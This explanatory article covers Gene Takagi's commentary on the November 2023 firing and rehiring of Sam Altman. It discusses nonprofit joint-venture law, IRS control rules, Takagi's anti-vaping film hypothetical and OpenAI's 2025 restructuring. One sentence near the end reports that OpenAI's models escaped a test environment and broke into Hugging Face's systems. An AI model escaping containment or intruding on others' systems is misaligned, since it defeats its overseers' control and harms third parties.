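# Gene Takagi on the OpenAI Board Crisis and Sam Altman's Firing in November 2023

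## The firing of Sam Altman and what Gene Takagi published about it

Gene Takagi is a San Francisco lawyer who represents charities and other nonprofit organisations. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the business. Takagi used the episode to explain how American nonprofit law treats a charity that raises money from private investors. He wrote a two-part hypothetical case about an anti-vaping film, discussed OpenAI on the podcast *Nonprofit Radio*, and published a short blog post to go with the podcast.

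Takagi is a principal of NEO Law Group, a law firm for nonprofits, and contributing publisher of its Nonprofit Law Blog. According to the blog's *Gene Takagi* page, last updated in July 2021, he had represented over 800 nonprofits on corporate, tax and charitable trust matters and lectured part-time at Columbia University. He also sat on the board of BoardSource, which advises nonprofit boards. A committee of the American Bar Association named him Outstanding Nonprofit Lawyer in 2016. Earlier he had been a corporate attorney at a large firm, a professor of nonprofit law at the University of San Francisco and a division director at the San Francisco SPCA, an animal charity. The page does not mention any expertise in artificial intelligence.

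The directors of a charity had the power to dismiss Altman, and nonprofit law sets out what such directors may and must do. In the post accompanying the Nonprofit Law Blog's podcast, *Nonprofit Radio*, Takagi remarked that most stories about the "brouhaha" did not discuss the nonprofit laws that may have shaped OpenAI's structure and its board's decisions.

### Four legal terms

A charitable nonprofit is a corporation that has no owners, must serve a charitable purpose, and is exempt from tax under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. It may charge for what it does and end a year with a surplus, but it has no shareholders who could claim that money.

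Its directors owe it a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty. Care roughly means paying attention and informing oneself before deciding, and loyalty means putting the organisation ahead of one's own interests. The directors of an ordinary business corporation owe these duties to the corporation and its shareholders, so the investors' return is a large part of what they must look after. Directors of a charitable nonprofit owe loyalty to the organisation and its purpose. Some lawyers add a third duty, obedience to that purpose. Mark Franco, a partner at the law firm Rimon, lists all three in remarks to the legal news service Law360, which Rimon (2026) summarised. He adds that nonprofit boards generally have broad discretion in choosing and removing executives.

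A limited liability company, or LLC, is a business whose owners risk only what they put in. State law leaves most of its internal rules to a contract, the operating agreement, which sets the company's purpose, management and owners' rights. Two LLCs that look alike in public filings can therefore work quite differently. The agreement is usually private, and an outsider who has not seen it has to guess who can overrule whom.

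A charity may own or control a for-profit company. Mooney points out in *OpenAI and the Pairing of Charities with For-profit LLCs* that charities have long worked alongside for-profit companies and sometimes controlled them. OpenAI stood out for the amount of money involved.

### OpenAI's structure in 2023

Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI in 2015 as a research laboratory and made it a Delaware nonprofit corporation with 501(c)(3) status. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity; OpenAI defines the term as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said the founders thought a public charity was the most effective vehicle for that mission. The company wrote this account ten years later, while defending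 a plan to restructure, so it is not neutral.

As a charity, OpenAI had no shares to sell, and by 2019 its leaders had concluded that their research would need a great deal of money. They set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit, the capped-profit subsidiary, in which investors could earn a return up to a ceiling. Rose Chan Loui, who heads a centre on nonprofit law at UCLA, puts the ceiling at 100 times the investment, with the rest going to the nonprofit. On that figure, someone who invested $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. The cap would limit investors' returns only if OpenAI became enormously valuable.

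Control was the more important protection. According to Chicago Booth's podcast *Capitalisn’t*, the nonprofit held the voting control and investors had to accept terms that tied the company to the mission. Confino (2023) reported in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that Microsoft had invested $13 billion by November 2023 but had no seat on the board. The big venture capital firms had none either. Shareholders who dislike a board's decision can normally vote the directors out, but OpenAI's investors had no such vote. Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told Confino that the board could "essentially take decisions unilaterally", but she added that the people who provide the capital have considerable influence regardless of the governance documents. Investors could withhold future money, depending on the terms of their deals, and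 Microsoft could withhold the computing power that OpenAI's products ran on.

Confino went further and wrote that the board "answers to no one". This is true of investors, but state attorneys general supervise charities and their assets. The California Attorney General (2025) invoked this authority over OpenAI, a Delaware corporation with assets in California, when the company later sought to reorganise. The line in OpenAI's charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", expresses the mission well enough, but humanity cannot sue to enforce such a duty. In law, the directors owed their duties to the nonprofit and its charitable purpose, and outside enforcement fell mainly to public officials.

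This structure no longer exists. Under the terms that OpenAI and California's attorney general signed in October 2025, the LLC was to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. The nonprofit was to keep control. Everything Takagi wrote about OpenAI in 2023 concerns the earlier structure.

### The events of 17 to 22 November 2023

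On the morning of Friday 17 November, the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The other three came from outside: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman that day.

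The only reason they gave was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board's work, according to the announcement quoted by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). Fortune (2023) reported the next day that OpenAI had declined to explain what he had not been candid about. Brockman had not known that the meeting would take place, although a chair usually calls a board's meetings. He learned from Sutskever in a separate call that he had lost his own board seat, and then resigned from the company. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, learned of the dismissal a minute before the public did. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

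Over the weekend, OpenAI told its staff that Altman's dismissal had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. Fortune (2023) reported on 20 November that the company blamed a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board. Murati meanwhile pushed to bring Altman and Brockman back in different roles, but the directors replaced her as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.

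By Monday 20 November, more than 700 of roughly 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and reinstated both men. Nadella had offered Altman a job at Microsoft and told Bloomberg that any OpenAI staff who wanted to leave would be welcome there too. Sutskever now backed Altman's return, which left three of the four directors who had made the decision still supporting it. Ellen Aprill, Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, three scholars of nonprofit law, observe in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* that the protest might have carried more weight if the employees had not stood to profit from a company valued at $80 billion to $90 billion.

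None of this changed the board's legal position. *Few ways to force OpenAI governance changes*, a Reuters article published on 22 November, reported legal experts' view that few people could compel the company to change its governance, and that Nadella was not one of them (Godoy, 2023). By then the directors had given way. Late on 21 November, San Francisco time, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return as chief executive under a new initial board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Of the four directors who had acted against Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat (Fortune, 2024). Neither Altman nor Brockman regained his seat at first.

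Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, saw the crisis as a fight between OpenAI's nonprofit and for-profit sides, which the for-profit side won. That fairly describes the outcome, since people with money or jobs at stake reversed a decision they had no vote on, but it explains the dismissal less well. The directors had not accused Altman of putting profit before the mission, the message to staff suggested other reasons, and Public Citizen concedes that the board's motive remained unclear. Toner gave fuller reasons only after Takagi wrote, first in 2024 and again as a witness in May 2026, when the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) covered her testimony.

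### Takagi's texts

Two days after Altman's dismissal, *Nonprofit Resources of the Week* (2023), a reading list on Takagi's Nonprofit Law Blog, included Kevin Roose's *New York Times* article on the dismissal among links on fundraising platforms and worker stress. The list included no commentary on the case.

Takagi published Part One of *An OpenAI-Inspired Nonprofit Law Story* on the Nonprofit Law Blog on 22 November 2023, the day much of the country learned of Altman's return. It is a law-school-style hypothetical in which investors press a charity's board to let them turn its anti-vaping documentary into a commercial romance, and it ends with the question of what the board should do. Part Two, also on the blog, works through the law and offers the board three options. It is undated but probably appeared in late November or early December 2023, since Takagi linked to both parts in the podcast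 post and described them there as several weeks old.

OpenAI appears in the story only in the titles and in one line at the head of Part Two. Nobody in it fires a chief executive or complains of a lack of candour. Takagi evidently based the story on the news of a charity's board under pressure from investors and left out the dismissal. That was prudent in a week when the directors had offered a single vague reason for it, but it means the story is good evidence only of how he thought nonprofit law applies to a charity with outside investors, and not of what he thought had happened inside OpenAI.

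Takagi spoke about OpenAI by name in December 2023, in episode 670 of *Nonprofit Radio*, Tony Martignetti's weekly podcast for people who run nonprofits. The podcast had about 13,000 listeners, and Takagi had contributed to it regularly since 2010. His stated theme for the episode was the lessons of "nonprofit collaborations heavily influenced by money".

Of Takagi's written texts on the crisis, only the short blog post that accompanied the episode deals with OpenAI directly. He summarised the affair as a conflict between the LLC's chief executive and the nonprofit's board, then the "havoc" of the dismissal and then the rehiring. He linked to OpenAI's description of its structure, its two announcements and two magazine articles. Beside the link to one of the articles, *How to Stop Another OpenAI Meltdown* by Paresh Dave in *Wired*, he disclosed that he had given Dave "some very general background".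 His only known part in the press coverage was as a background source, and no published news quotation of him on the firing has surfaced.

The Nonprofit Law Blog's weekly lists linked to other specialists in nonprofit law who said more about OpenAI itself. Its *Curated Nonprofit Resources of the Week* (2023) for 10 December opened with a post in which Benjamin Leff asked whether this was the nonprofit law story of the decade. Five weeks later, the blog's *Nonprofit Resources of the Week* (2024) included an article by Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz on a charity board's control of its subsidiaries, and a post by Darryll Jones on OpenAI's joint venture. The links do not mean that Takagi shares the writers' conclusions. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, for instance, argued that the directors who removed Altman may have been fulfilling their fiduciary duty by checking whether he ran the company to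 advance its legal purposes. Takagi does not judge the real directors in his blog texts.

Takagi wrote in the podcast post that it was "difficult to state with any certainty" how questions of legal compliance had led to the events, particularly without access to the LLC's operating agreement. He suspected that the LLC was what nonprofit lawyers call a joint venture.

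## How a charity can control a for-profit company

On the Nonprofit Law Blog, Takagi described a nonprofit joint venture as a company in which a charity holds a stake to advance its mission, not just as a prudent investment. He suspected that OpenAI's LLC was one. If he was right, the nonprofit had a tax reason to keep control of the business, apart from the founders' preference, because a charity that shares a company with investors can lose its tax exemption if it gives up too much control.

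A charity can also own shares in a company just for the return. If its endowment buys Microsoft shares, it has no need to influence what Microsoft does. Or it can own a business outright. Rose Chan Loui gave the example of a spaghetti factory in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. The factory pays tax because it has nothing to do with the charitable purpose, and all the remaining profit goes to the charity. In a joint venture, outside investors also have a claim on the profit, and the company does the charity's own work.

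### The tax rule

Section 501(c)(3) exempts organisations that operate "exclusively" for charitable purposes, which in practice means that only an insubstantial part of their activities may serve any other purpose. An LLC with several owners normally counts as a partnership for federal tax, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) treats a partnership's activities as those of its partners. So if a charity puts its hospital into an LLC and the other owner runs it for profit, the IRS will regard the charity as running a hospital for profit.

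The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 98-15* (1998), a published ruling on how the agency applies the law, allows a charity to join such a venture if doing so furthers a charitable purpose and the arrangement leaves the charity free to act exclusively for that purpose, with only incidental benefit to the investors. *Nonprofit Joint Ventures*, a short guide on Takagi's Nonprofit Law Blog, explains that a private benefit is incidental only if it is small compared with the public benefit and is either unintentional or necessary for the public to benefit at all.

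The guide also requires the charity to have control. A charity that contributes all its assets should choose a majority of the company's governing body, or choose half and have extra protections, such as the power to dismiss the chief executive. A charity that contributes only some of its assets needs to control only the charitable activities.

The IRS ruling is based on two hypothetical hospitals. Each needs money, so it puts all its operating assets into an LLC that it owns jointly with a for-profit hospital company. Each hospital receives a stake proportional to its contribution and plans to spend its share of the profits on health grants.

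| | Hospital that keeps its exemption | Hospital that loses its exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Board of the LLC | Hospital picks three members, investor picks two | Each side picks three |
| Purpose in the LLC's documents | Community health, which overrides profit | Running health care facilities, with no charitable duty |
| Day-to-day manager | Unrelated firm; renewal needs mutual consent | Investor's subsidiary, which can renew on its own |
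| Top executives | Board majority selects them | Two people who used to work for the investor |

The hospital with three of five board seats can decide budgets, payouts and new services by itself. A hospital with three of six can block decisions but not make them alone, so it needs the vote of at least one director chosen by the investor to start a programme for patients whom the company neglects. Its own directors also rely on executives with ties to the investor for information.

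In *Update on Health Care Joint Venture Arrangements*, a training text for IRS staff, Salins and Friedlander decline to call any one of these facts decisive. They write that letting the hospital decide whether to renew the manager's contract for a set term would not have been enough, because the manager could still have influenced its own pay and which issues reached the board. Holding the manager to community-benefit standards would not have been enough either, because it would still have been linked to the investor. The ruling does not give the size of the ownership stakes.

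Courts took a similar approach to real ventures. Redlands Surgical Services, a California nonprofit, existed only to hold a share in a surgery centre. It received 46 per cent of its partnership's profits and chose two of the four managing directors. An affiliate of the investor ran the centre under a 15-year contract, which it could choose to extend by ten years, and the centre had no written duty to serve a charitable purpose. In *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1999), the United States Tax Court denied the nonprofit a tax exemption because it had ceded "effective control". The Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in 2001.

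The case of St. David's, a hospital charity in Austin, Texas, is closer to OpenAI's, because the charity had real powers and the dispute was about whether it could use them. In 1996 St. David's put all its hospitals into a partnership with HCA, a for-profit chain. The charity held 45.9 per cent of the partnership, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. It also had half the board seats, the right to remove the chief executive and a limited right to dissolve the partnership. An HCA subsidiary was to manage the hospitals until 2050.

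In the Fifth Circuit's *St. David's Health Care System v. United States of America* (2003), the judges questioned whether these powers gave the charity control. They reasoned that a veto lets a charity block actions but not necessarily initiate them. They also doubted that HCA would take a threat of dissolution seriously, because HCA had hospitals all over the country, while a non-compete clause would have shut St. David's out of Austin, the only place it served, for two years. They sent the case back for trial, and in March 2004 a jury found for St. David's. The government did not appeal, according to the Health Law Blog's *U.S. won't appeal jury verdict in St. David's case* (2004). So a minority stake and half the board seats can be enough, if the charity can show that it kept control in practice.

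### Takagi's four safeguards and OpenAI's published terms

The venture in Takagi's anti-vaping story has good lawyers. In Part One, on the Nonprofit Law Blog, its governing documents contain four terms, all of which the investors saw before they bought in:

- the nonprofit's participation must further its charitable purpose;
- the arrangement must let the nonprofit act exclusively for that purpose and benefit the other investors only incidentally;
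- nobody may operate the venture primarily to benefit its owners and investors;
- the nonprofit is the manager and ultimate governing body.

Takagi says the law does not require all of these, but he does not say which are optional. The first two restate the IRS test almost word for word. Making the nonprofit the sole manager probably goes furthest beyond the legal minimum, since a bare majority of the board is enough according to the guide on his blog, and in some ventures less is enough.

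OpenAI published parts of its operating agreement, which include terms close to most of those on this list. Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by lawyers and a former OpenAI employee, quoted them in a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The LLC "exists to advance" the nonprofit's mission, which matches the requirement of a charitable purpose. Its duty to the mission takes precedence over any obligation to make a profit, so nobody was supposed to run it mainly for its investors. As for the manager, the nonprofit wholly owned and controlled a company called OpenAI GP LLC, which had the power to govern the for-profit subsidiary, according to OpenAI's website. Each investor also received a notice, which Fried and Reiter (2026) reproduce in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, advising them to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation".

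The limit on private benefit is harder to meet. OpenAI relied mainly on its cap on returns, which Chan Loui calculated in the 80,000 Hours interview would have let Microsoft take $1 trillion on a $10 billion investment. A gain that large is incidental only if the public gains far more, as OpenAI's founders presumably expected. Chan Loui also thought the work began to look commercial with ChatGPT. OpenAI told California's attorney general in May 2025 that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations.

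Takagi's suspicion was probably right. OpenAI combined a charity and outside investors in one company that did the charity's own work, on terms much like those he would recommend. But this is inferred from extracts of the agreement, whose detailed list of the nonprofit's powers was still private in 2025. Takagi also wrote his safeguards for a hypothetical company and did not check them against OpenAI's.

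None of the four terms depends on how much of the company the nonprofit owns. Takagi's film charity now owns only a tenth of its venture but remains the manager. OpenAI's nonprofit had full control of the management with about 2 per cent of the equity, according to 2023 figures in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). Fried and Reiter put Microsoft's share of the LLC at 49 per cent. OpenAI's website called Microsoft a minority owner until December 2023, when it changed the description to say that Microsoft had only a right to profits. Under either description, Microsoft had no vote on who governed the company.

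A small stake without such a contract gives a charity little control. The IRS ruling cites Housing Pioneers, a charity that held 1 per cent of several partnerships as a general partner. General partners normally have management powers, but the charity's agreement gave it no management responsibilities, and the courts refused it a tax exemption.

### The analysis by Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz

*The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, by Ellen Aprill and UCLA's Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, describes the chain of control in more detail than Takagi did. In its account, employees and early investors put money into a limited partnership that held most of OpenAI LLC, the company in which Microsoft invested. The nonprofit governed both through one small company it owned, OpenAI GP LLC, which was the partnership's general partner and OpenAI LLC's manager.

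They do not use the term "joint venture" in that article, but their account fits it. They are also more definite than Takagi about the arrangement's purpose, which was to make the charity's legal purposes govern the whole enterprise. Takagi's story concentrates on what the documents should contain, while they argue that even the best structure is useless unless the directors act on their fiduciary duties. They expected the profit incentives to make that very hard.

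By late 2024, Chan Loui was also worried about the amount of outside money in OpenAI. She told 80,000 Hours that most of the for-profit subsidiaries she had seen were wholly or almost wholly owned by their charities, while OpenAI had enough outside money to "completely engulf the nonprofit". The nonprofit had reported about $19 million in assets for 2022, and its for-profit subsidiary had reached a valuation of about $156 billion.

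### What legal control was worth in November 2023

The directors' legal control worked as the documents provided, and no investor could overrule them. But a contract that makes a charity the manager of a company does not oblige engineers to stay or investors to keep supplying money and computers. Once nearly all the staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, the directors risked controlling a company with very little left in it.

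The Fifth Circuit's doubts about St. David's apply here too. A threat to let the venture fail is credible only if the charity can accept the consequences of carrying it out. OpenAI's directors at first seemed willing to let the company fail. Fried and Reiter recount that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die, and that one of them answered that its destruction "could be consistent with the board’s mission". That may be legally correct, since the directors owed their loyalty to the charity and its purpose. But much of the staff would have taken their knowledge to Microsoft, which the nonprofit did not control, and the directors gave way within days.

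It is unclear whether this amounted to a loss of "effective control" in the tax sense. The IRS ruling cites est of Hawaii, a nonprofit that was denied tax exemption because for-profit companies directed its activities through contracts, although they had no formal power over it. Microsoft's leverage was also informal, but the pressure on OpenAI's board concerned one decision, and much of it came from employees.

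Fried and Reiter argue that directors who guard a mission and cannot be removed by investors may do too much, harming both the investors and the mission. Most critics worry about the opposite risk, that such directors will give in to investors. In Fried and Reiter's account, OpenAI's directors nearly wiped out the investors, yet Altman ended up back in charge and several safety-minded researchers eventually left. Their other example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors tried to stop sales in Israel. Its owner, Unilever, lost billions in market value during the dispute, and the sales continued.

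Two companies are a small sample, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. The authors also concede that OpenAI's directors may have had reasons other than safety. They suggest that investor-appointed directors might have avoided the crisis, but a charity that gave investors the power to appoint its directors would have risked its tax exemption. The paper is more persuasive about the practical danger of OpenAI's arrangement, in which the board had the authority to start a fight it lacked the means to win.

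### Control after October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. It dropped that plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, according to Delaware News (2025), the state government's news service. The nonprofit managed the business under an operating agreement until the LLC became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. It now relies on special voting shares, called Class N stock, and on conditions that the attorneys general obtained in return for not objecting.

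Not For Private Gain counts 20 of these conditions. The most important concern the board and safety:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the corporation's directors and may remove them, although nearly the same people sit on both boards.
- On safety and security the directors must consider only the mission. On other matters they may weigh it against shareholders' interests.
- The nonprofit's safety and security committee can halt the release of a model, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow.
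- The attorneys general must have 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow the nonprofit's rights.

*CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, describes the charity's power to remove directors as exclusive. Not For Private Gain, which drew on the corporate filings, found that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove them, though the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

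The nonprofit's equity rose from about 2 per cent to 26 per cent, but its control narrowed and it gave up its right to all profits above the old caps. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the nonprofit could sell the whole 26 per cent and still choose the board through its Class N stock.

The tax argument behind Takagi's suspicion probably matters less under this arrangement. The Nonprofit Law Blog guide notes that benefit corporations are generally taxable corporations, so the IRS does not attribute their activities to the charity as it does a partnership's. The guide mentions them as a possible structure for a joint venture when the charity wants to protect its mission. At OpenAI, much of that protection now comes from promises to state officials.

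Some evidence suggests that the new powers work. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), reviewing the arrangement in September, welcomed this but found no public sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help the committee, whose members are part-time directors. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. The campaign could not establish whether the committee knew of the security failures that led up to the incident.

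OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security", the phrase that sets the limits of the committee's authority. California's attorney general is investigating the company, according to Bracy. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the nonprofit's Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights would remain in force after the sale.

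## What directors owe the mission when investors push back

Takagi's fictional charity still manages its company when the investors turn against it, so its directors must decide how to use that power. In Part One, on the Nonprofit Law Blog, someone who has recently lost a child to throat cancer gives an anti-vaping charity $2 million. The charity accepts the money as a restricted gift, which it may spend only on a film about the dangers of vaping. It hires a filmmaker and produces a documentary but still needs money for marketing and distribution.

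The board therefore moves the film, worth $2 million, into a new for-profit company and sells stakes in the company to a few wealthy investors for $8 million. Some of the investors then persuade the filmmaker and the charity's founder to back a different film, a romance between an anti-vaping advocate and the chief executive of an e-cigarette company. The chief executive would be likeable and "super-cool", even while vaping, though the investors would allow an anti-vaping message in the end credits. They have lined up another $10 million and cameos by famous actors. They also threaten the charity's directors, who cannot agree on what to do.

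| | Charity's contribution | Investors' money | Total | Charity's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | $2 million (the film) | $8 million | $10 million | 20% |
| After the second round | $2 million (the film) | $18 million | $20 million | 10% |

These are shares of the capital. The charity would own exactly a tenth of the company only if the new investors paid the original price per share. If they paid more because the romance looked lucrative, the charity would own more than a tenth. Either way, it remains the manager under the company's documents.

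### The directors' two roles

In Part Two, also on the Nonprofit Law Blog, Takagi writes that the directors might have two legal roles. As fiduciaries of the charity, they must protect the charitable assets they put into the company. Because they also run the company's manager, they must advance the purposes stated in the company's governing documents. These roles do not conflict if the company exists only to make and show the documentary, but they may if its documents also require it to reach the biggest possible audience, because a romance with well-known actors would probably sell more tickets.

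The conflict looks fairly mild on the facts in Part One, because the investors accepted the charity's safeguards before they invested. They can complain that the directors are costing them money, but will find it hard to show that the directors broke a promise. Their better option is to change the LLC's documents, since the owners of an LLC can often rewrite its purpose. Takagi says the charity should have made sure no such change could pass without its approval.

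The founder's position is more awkward. Takagi counts the founder among the charity's board members, and a director who has already agreed to the investors' plan may have divided loyalties, especially if they would gain personally from the romance. Takagi does not return to this issue in Part Two.

### How the restriction reaches the film

The directors cannot simply choose the more profitable film, because they hold the documentary in charitable trust, which here means a legal obligation to use assets only for the charitable purpose for which people gave or produced them. Takagi applies this obligation first to the $2 million, then to the film the charity made with it, and then to the proceeds if the charity sells the film. Those proceeds must pay for another documentary on the same subject.

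Putting the film into a company ends the obligation only if the company pays fair market value, the price an informed buyer and seller would agree on without pressure. Takagi says the company did not pay that much.

The investors' lawyers could reply that the donor paid for the production of a film, and that the charity has produced one. But if that were all the restriction required, only the charity's general duty to its mission would have stopped it from selling the finished documentary to an e-cigarette maker that wanted to bury it. The lawyers might have a better argument from the wording of the gift, which was for "a film on the dangers of vaping". That need not be a documentary, although Takagi later writes as if it must. A drama about someone who becomes ill from vaping might qualify, but the proposed romance would not, because it has little to do with the dangers.

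Takagi does not explain why the charity's equity in the company would not count as payment for the film. In Part One the charity "capitalizes" the company with the film, and anyone who contributes capital normally receives equity in return. The film was worth $2 million, and after the first round the charity held a fifth of a company with $10 million in capital, which is also $2 million, so on paper it lost nothing.

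One possible reason, which he suggests later, is that the film was worth more than it had cost. A better one is that the investors bought into a company whose documents tied it to the charity's purpose, so the price they paid was for a share in a documentary. If the charity's equity at that price also released the film from its restriction, the investors would get the commercial rights for nothing. On this view, the equity counts as payment only for a film that still carries the restriction. Even if a court disagreed about the trust, the company's own documents would still restrict the investors.

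### The three options

Takagi offers the board three options, depending on what the company's documents allow. One is to insist on the documentary, even if that rules out a commercial film using some of the same footage. This respects the restriction on the gift, but the filmmaker and the other owners may withdraw their support. Takagi warns that the consequences could harm the charity and its mission even if the documentary comes out.

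The charity can instead sell its stake at fair market value, in which case the buyers would presumably replace it as manager. The company's shares have no market price, so the two sides would have to negotiate one at arm's length. Takagi suggests that the charity ask for a fixed payment, a share of the film's later earnings, a message in the end credits, and rights to some of the footage for a documentary to be released after the commercial film.

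The $2 million that the charity put in is probably too low a price. It is what the film cost to make, and the footage may be worth far more in a romance than in a documentary. Suppose a valuer puts the whole company at $60 million if it is free to make the romance (an invented figure, since Takagi gives none). A tenth of that is $6 million, three times the charity's contribution. Even $6 million may be too little, because the charity would also be giving up its power to block the romance, and without the romance the company might be worth much less. Chan Loui and Horwitz argued similarly in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025) that if OpenAI's nonprofit gave up control of the business, the price should include compensation for that loss.

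The last possibility is for the charity to step down as manager but remain an owner. It would have to keep the restrictions on the film in force or receive fair market value for it. The terms Takagi suggests are a separate documentary, the right to edit what the commercial film says about e-cigarettes, and an anti-vaping campaign. The charity might also share in the profits. But it would then have a small stake in a company it no longer governed, and if the investors broke their promises, it would have to sue them. It might also have trouble with the IRS, which Takagi does not mention in Part Two. An owner that has given up control would struggle to show that a commercial romance furthers its charitable purpose.

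The donor's restriction rules out the easier versions of both deals. It requires a documentary on the dangers of vaping, so neither a line in the end credits nor a publicity campaign would satisfy it. The charity also could not spend the hypothetical $6 million on school visits, although these would serve its general mission. Either deal must give the charity usable footage and enough money at the start to make the documentary. A share of future profits would be a poor substitute for that money, since the romance may flop. Delay is another drawback if the documentary has to wait until after a film that makes vaping look glamorous.

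The donor's consent might help the board remove the restriction, but Takagi says the donor would be horrified. Chan Loui and Horwitz explain that a court normally has to find a charity's existing purpose unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful before the charity can change it. The new purpose must then be as close as possible to the old one. If a court applied a similar test to the gift, the board would probably lose, because it has already made the documentary and only needs to get it shown.

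### Whether holding fast can breach the duty

Directors owe loyalty to the organisation as well as to its purpose, and a charity that has collapsed cannot educate anyone about vaping. If a board refuses to give in and the organisation collapses as a result, the board may have failed in the duty it was trying to fulfil.

A board that refuses its investors has usually not breached its duty, because courts look mostly at how directors reached a decision and much less at how it turned out. The board would be fairly safe if it obtained a valuation, worked out whether it could distribute the film without the investors, and then refused them. It would be more exposed if it wouldn't even consider an offer large enough to fund a better documentary. Fear of collapse does not entitle directors to misuse restricted assets, so if they sell the film to save the charity, they must get a proper price.

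In the story this danger is modest. The documentary already exists, and investors cannot normally take their money back because they dislike a decision. OpenAI's directors had much less protection because their research was unfinished and their staff were about to leave.

### How far the story fits OpenAI

Takagi does not match his characters to anyone at OpenAI, so these parallels are my inference. Donors paid for OpenAI's early research, as the bereaved parent paid for the film. In 2019 the nonprofit moved "substantially all" of its intellectual property, and all its employees, to the for-profit company, according to a January 2026 court order, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw, 2026). Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, while the nonprofit kept control and held a small stake. The donor's horror has a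 faint counterpart in a 2018 email in which Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans.

The comparison fits the crisis of November 2023 less well, because OpenAI's directors started that dispute themselves. A finished film is also easier to divide than a research company. The charity can let others make a romance and keep some footage for itself, but OpenAI's nonprofit could not easily have split off the safety-related part of a model that the business was selling.

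OpenAI's plans to restructure are closer to Takagi's option of stepping down as manager. In February 2022 Altman shared a plan with Microsoft that included removing the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk", according to the court order. The plan that OpenAI announced in December 2024 and later dropped would have left the nonprofit to make grants in health care, education and science. Chan Loui and Horwitz objected that such grants had little to do with making artificial general intelligence benefit humanity. They could accept the nonprofit giving up control if it received a fair price, had an independent board and monitored AI companies.

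Takagi could also stipulate in his story that the gift carried a restriction and that the company had not paid fair value for the film. People have disputed both points in OpenAI's case.

### The dispute over OpenAI's assets

In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general to act against OpenAI. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), they argued that California law dedicates everything a charity owns to charitable purposes, so all of OpenAI's assets were in charitable trust, whatever individual donors had said. They considered the 2019 transfer "technically acceptable" only because the nonprofit's board controlled the new company. In their view, the events of November 2023 proved that this control did not work, because people with a financial interest had overturned the board's decision.

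The petitioners also objected to a change in OpenAI's stated purpose. Its 2015 founding certificate said it would seek to "open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The later version replaced the promise to open-source the technology with a promise to distribute it. The petitioners argued that OpenAI could not use assets it held before the change for the new purpose. This is probably their weaker argument, because "when applicable" had always given OpenAI considerable discretion.

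OpenAI's lawyers replied in May in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They wrote that in 2019 the nonprofit had received a capped stake in the new company in return for its assets, in addition to its right to any profits left after the investors' caps. They said an independent valuation requested by the nonprofit's board supported the price as fair market value. They also said that the nonprofit's charitable assets now consisted mainly of this equity, and that nobody had diverted it to private use. The lawyers did not concede that everything the nonprofit owned was held in charitable trust, but said their argument held even if it was.

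If the valuation was sound, OpenAI has the better argument under Takagi's rule, because once a charity is paid fairly for an asset, the charitable obligation moves from the asset to whatever the charity received. The price also has to be judged by what people could know in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. But the letter gives no figure for the valuation, and the nonprofit's board controlled both sides of the deal, so much depends on the valuer. The nonprofit's right to leftover profits was also remote, since it would receive none until the company reached a cap of more than $250 billion, according to the court order. As with the film, there is also a question about what was sold. OpenAI's investors had agreed that the mission came before profit, so it is debatable whether the nonprofit's equity paid for the technology free of that condition.

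### Musk's lawsuit

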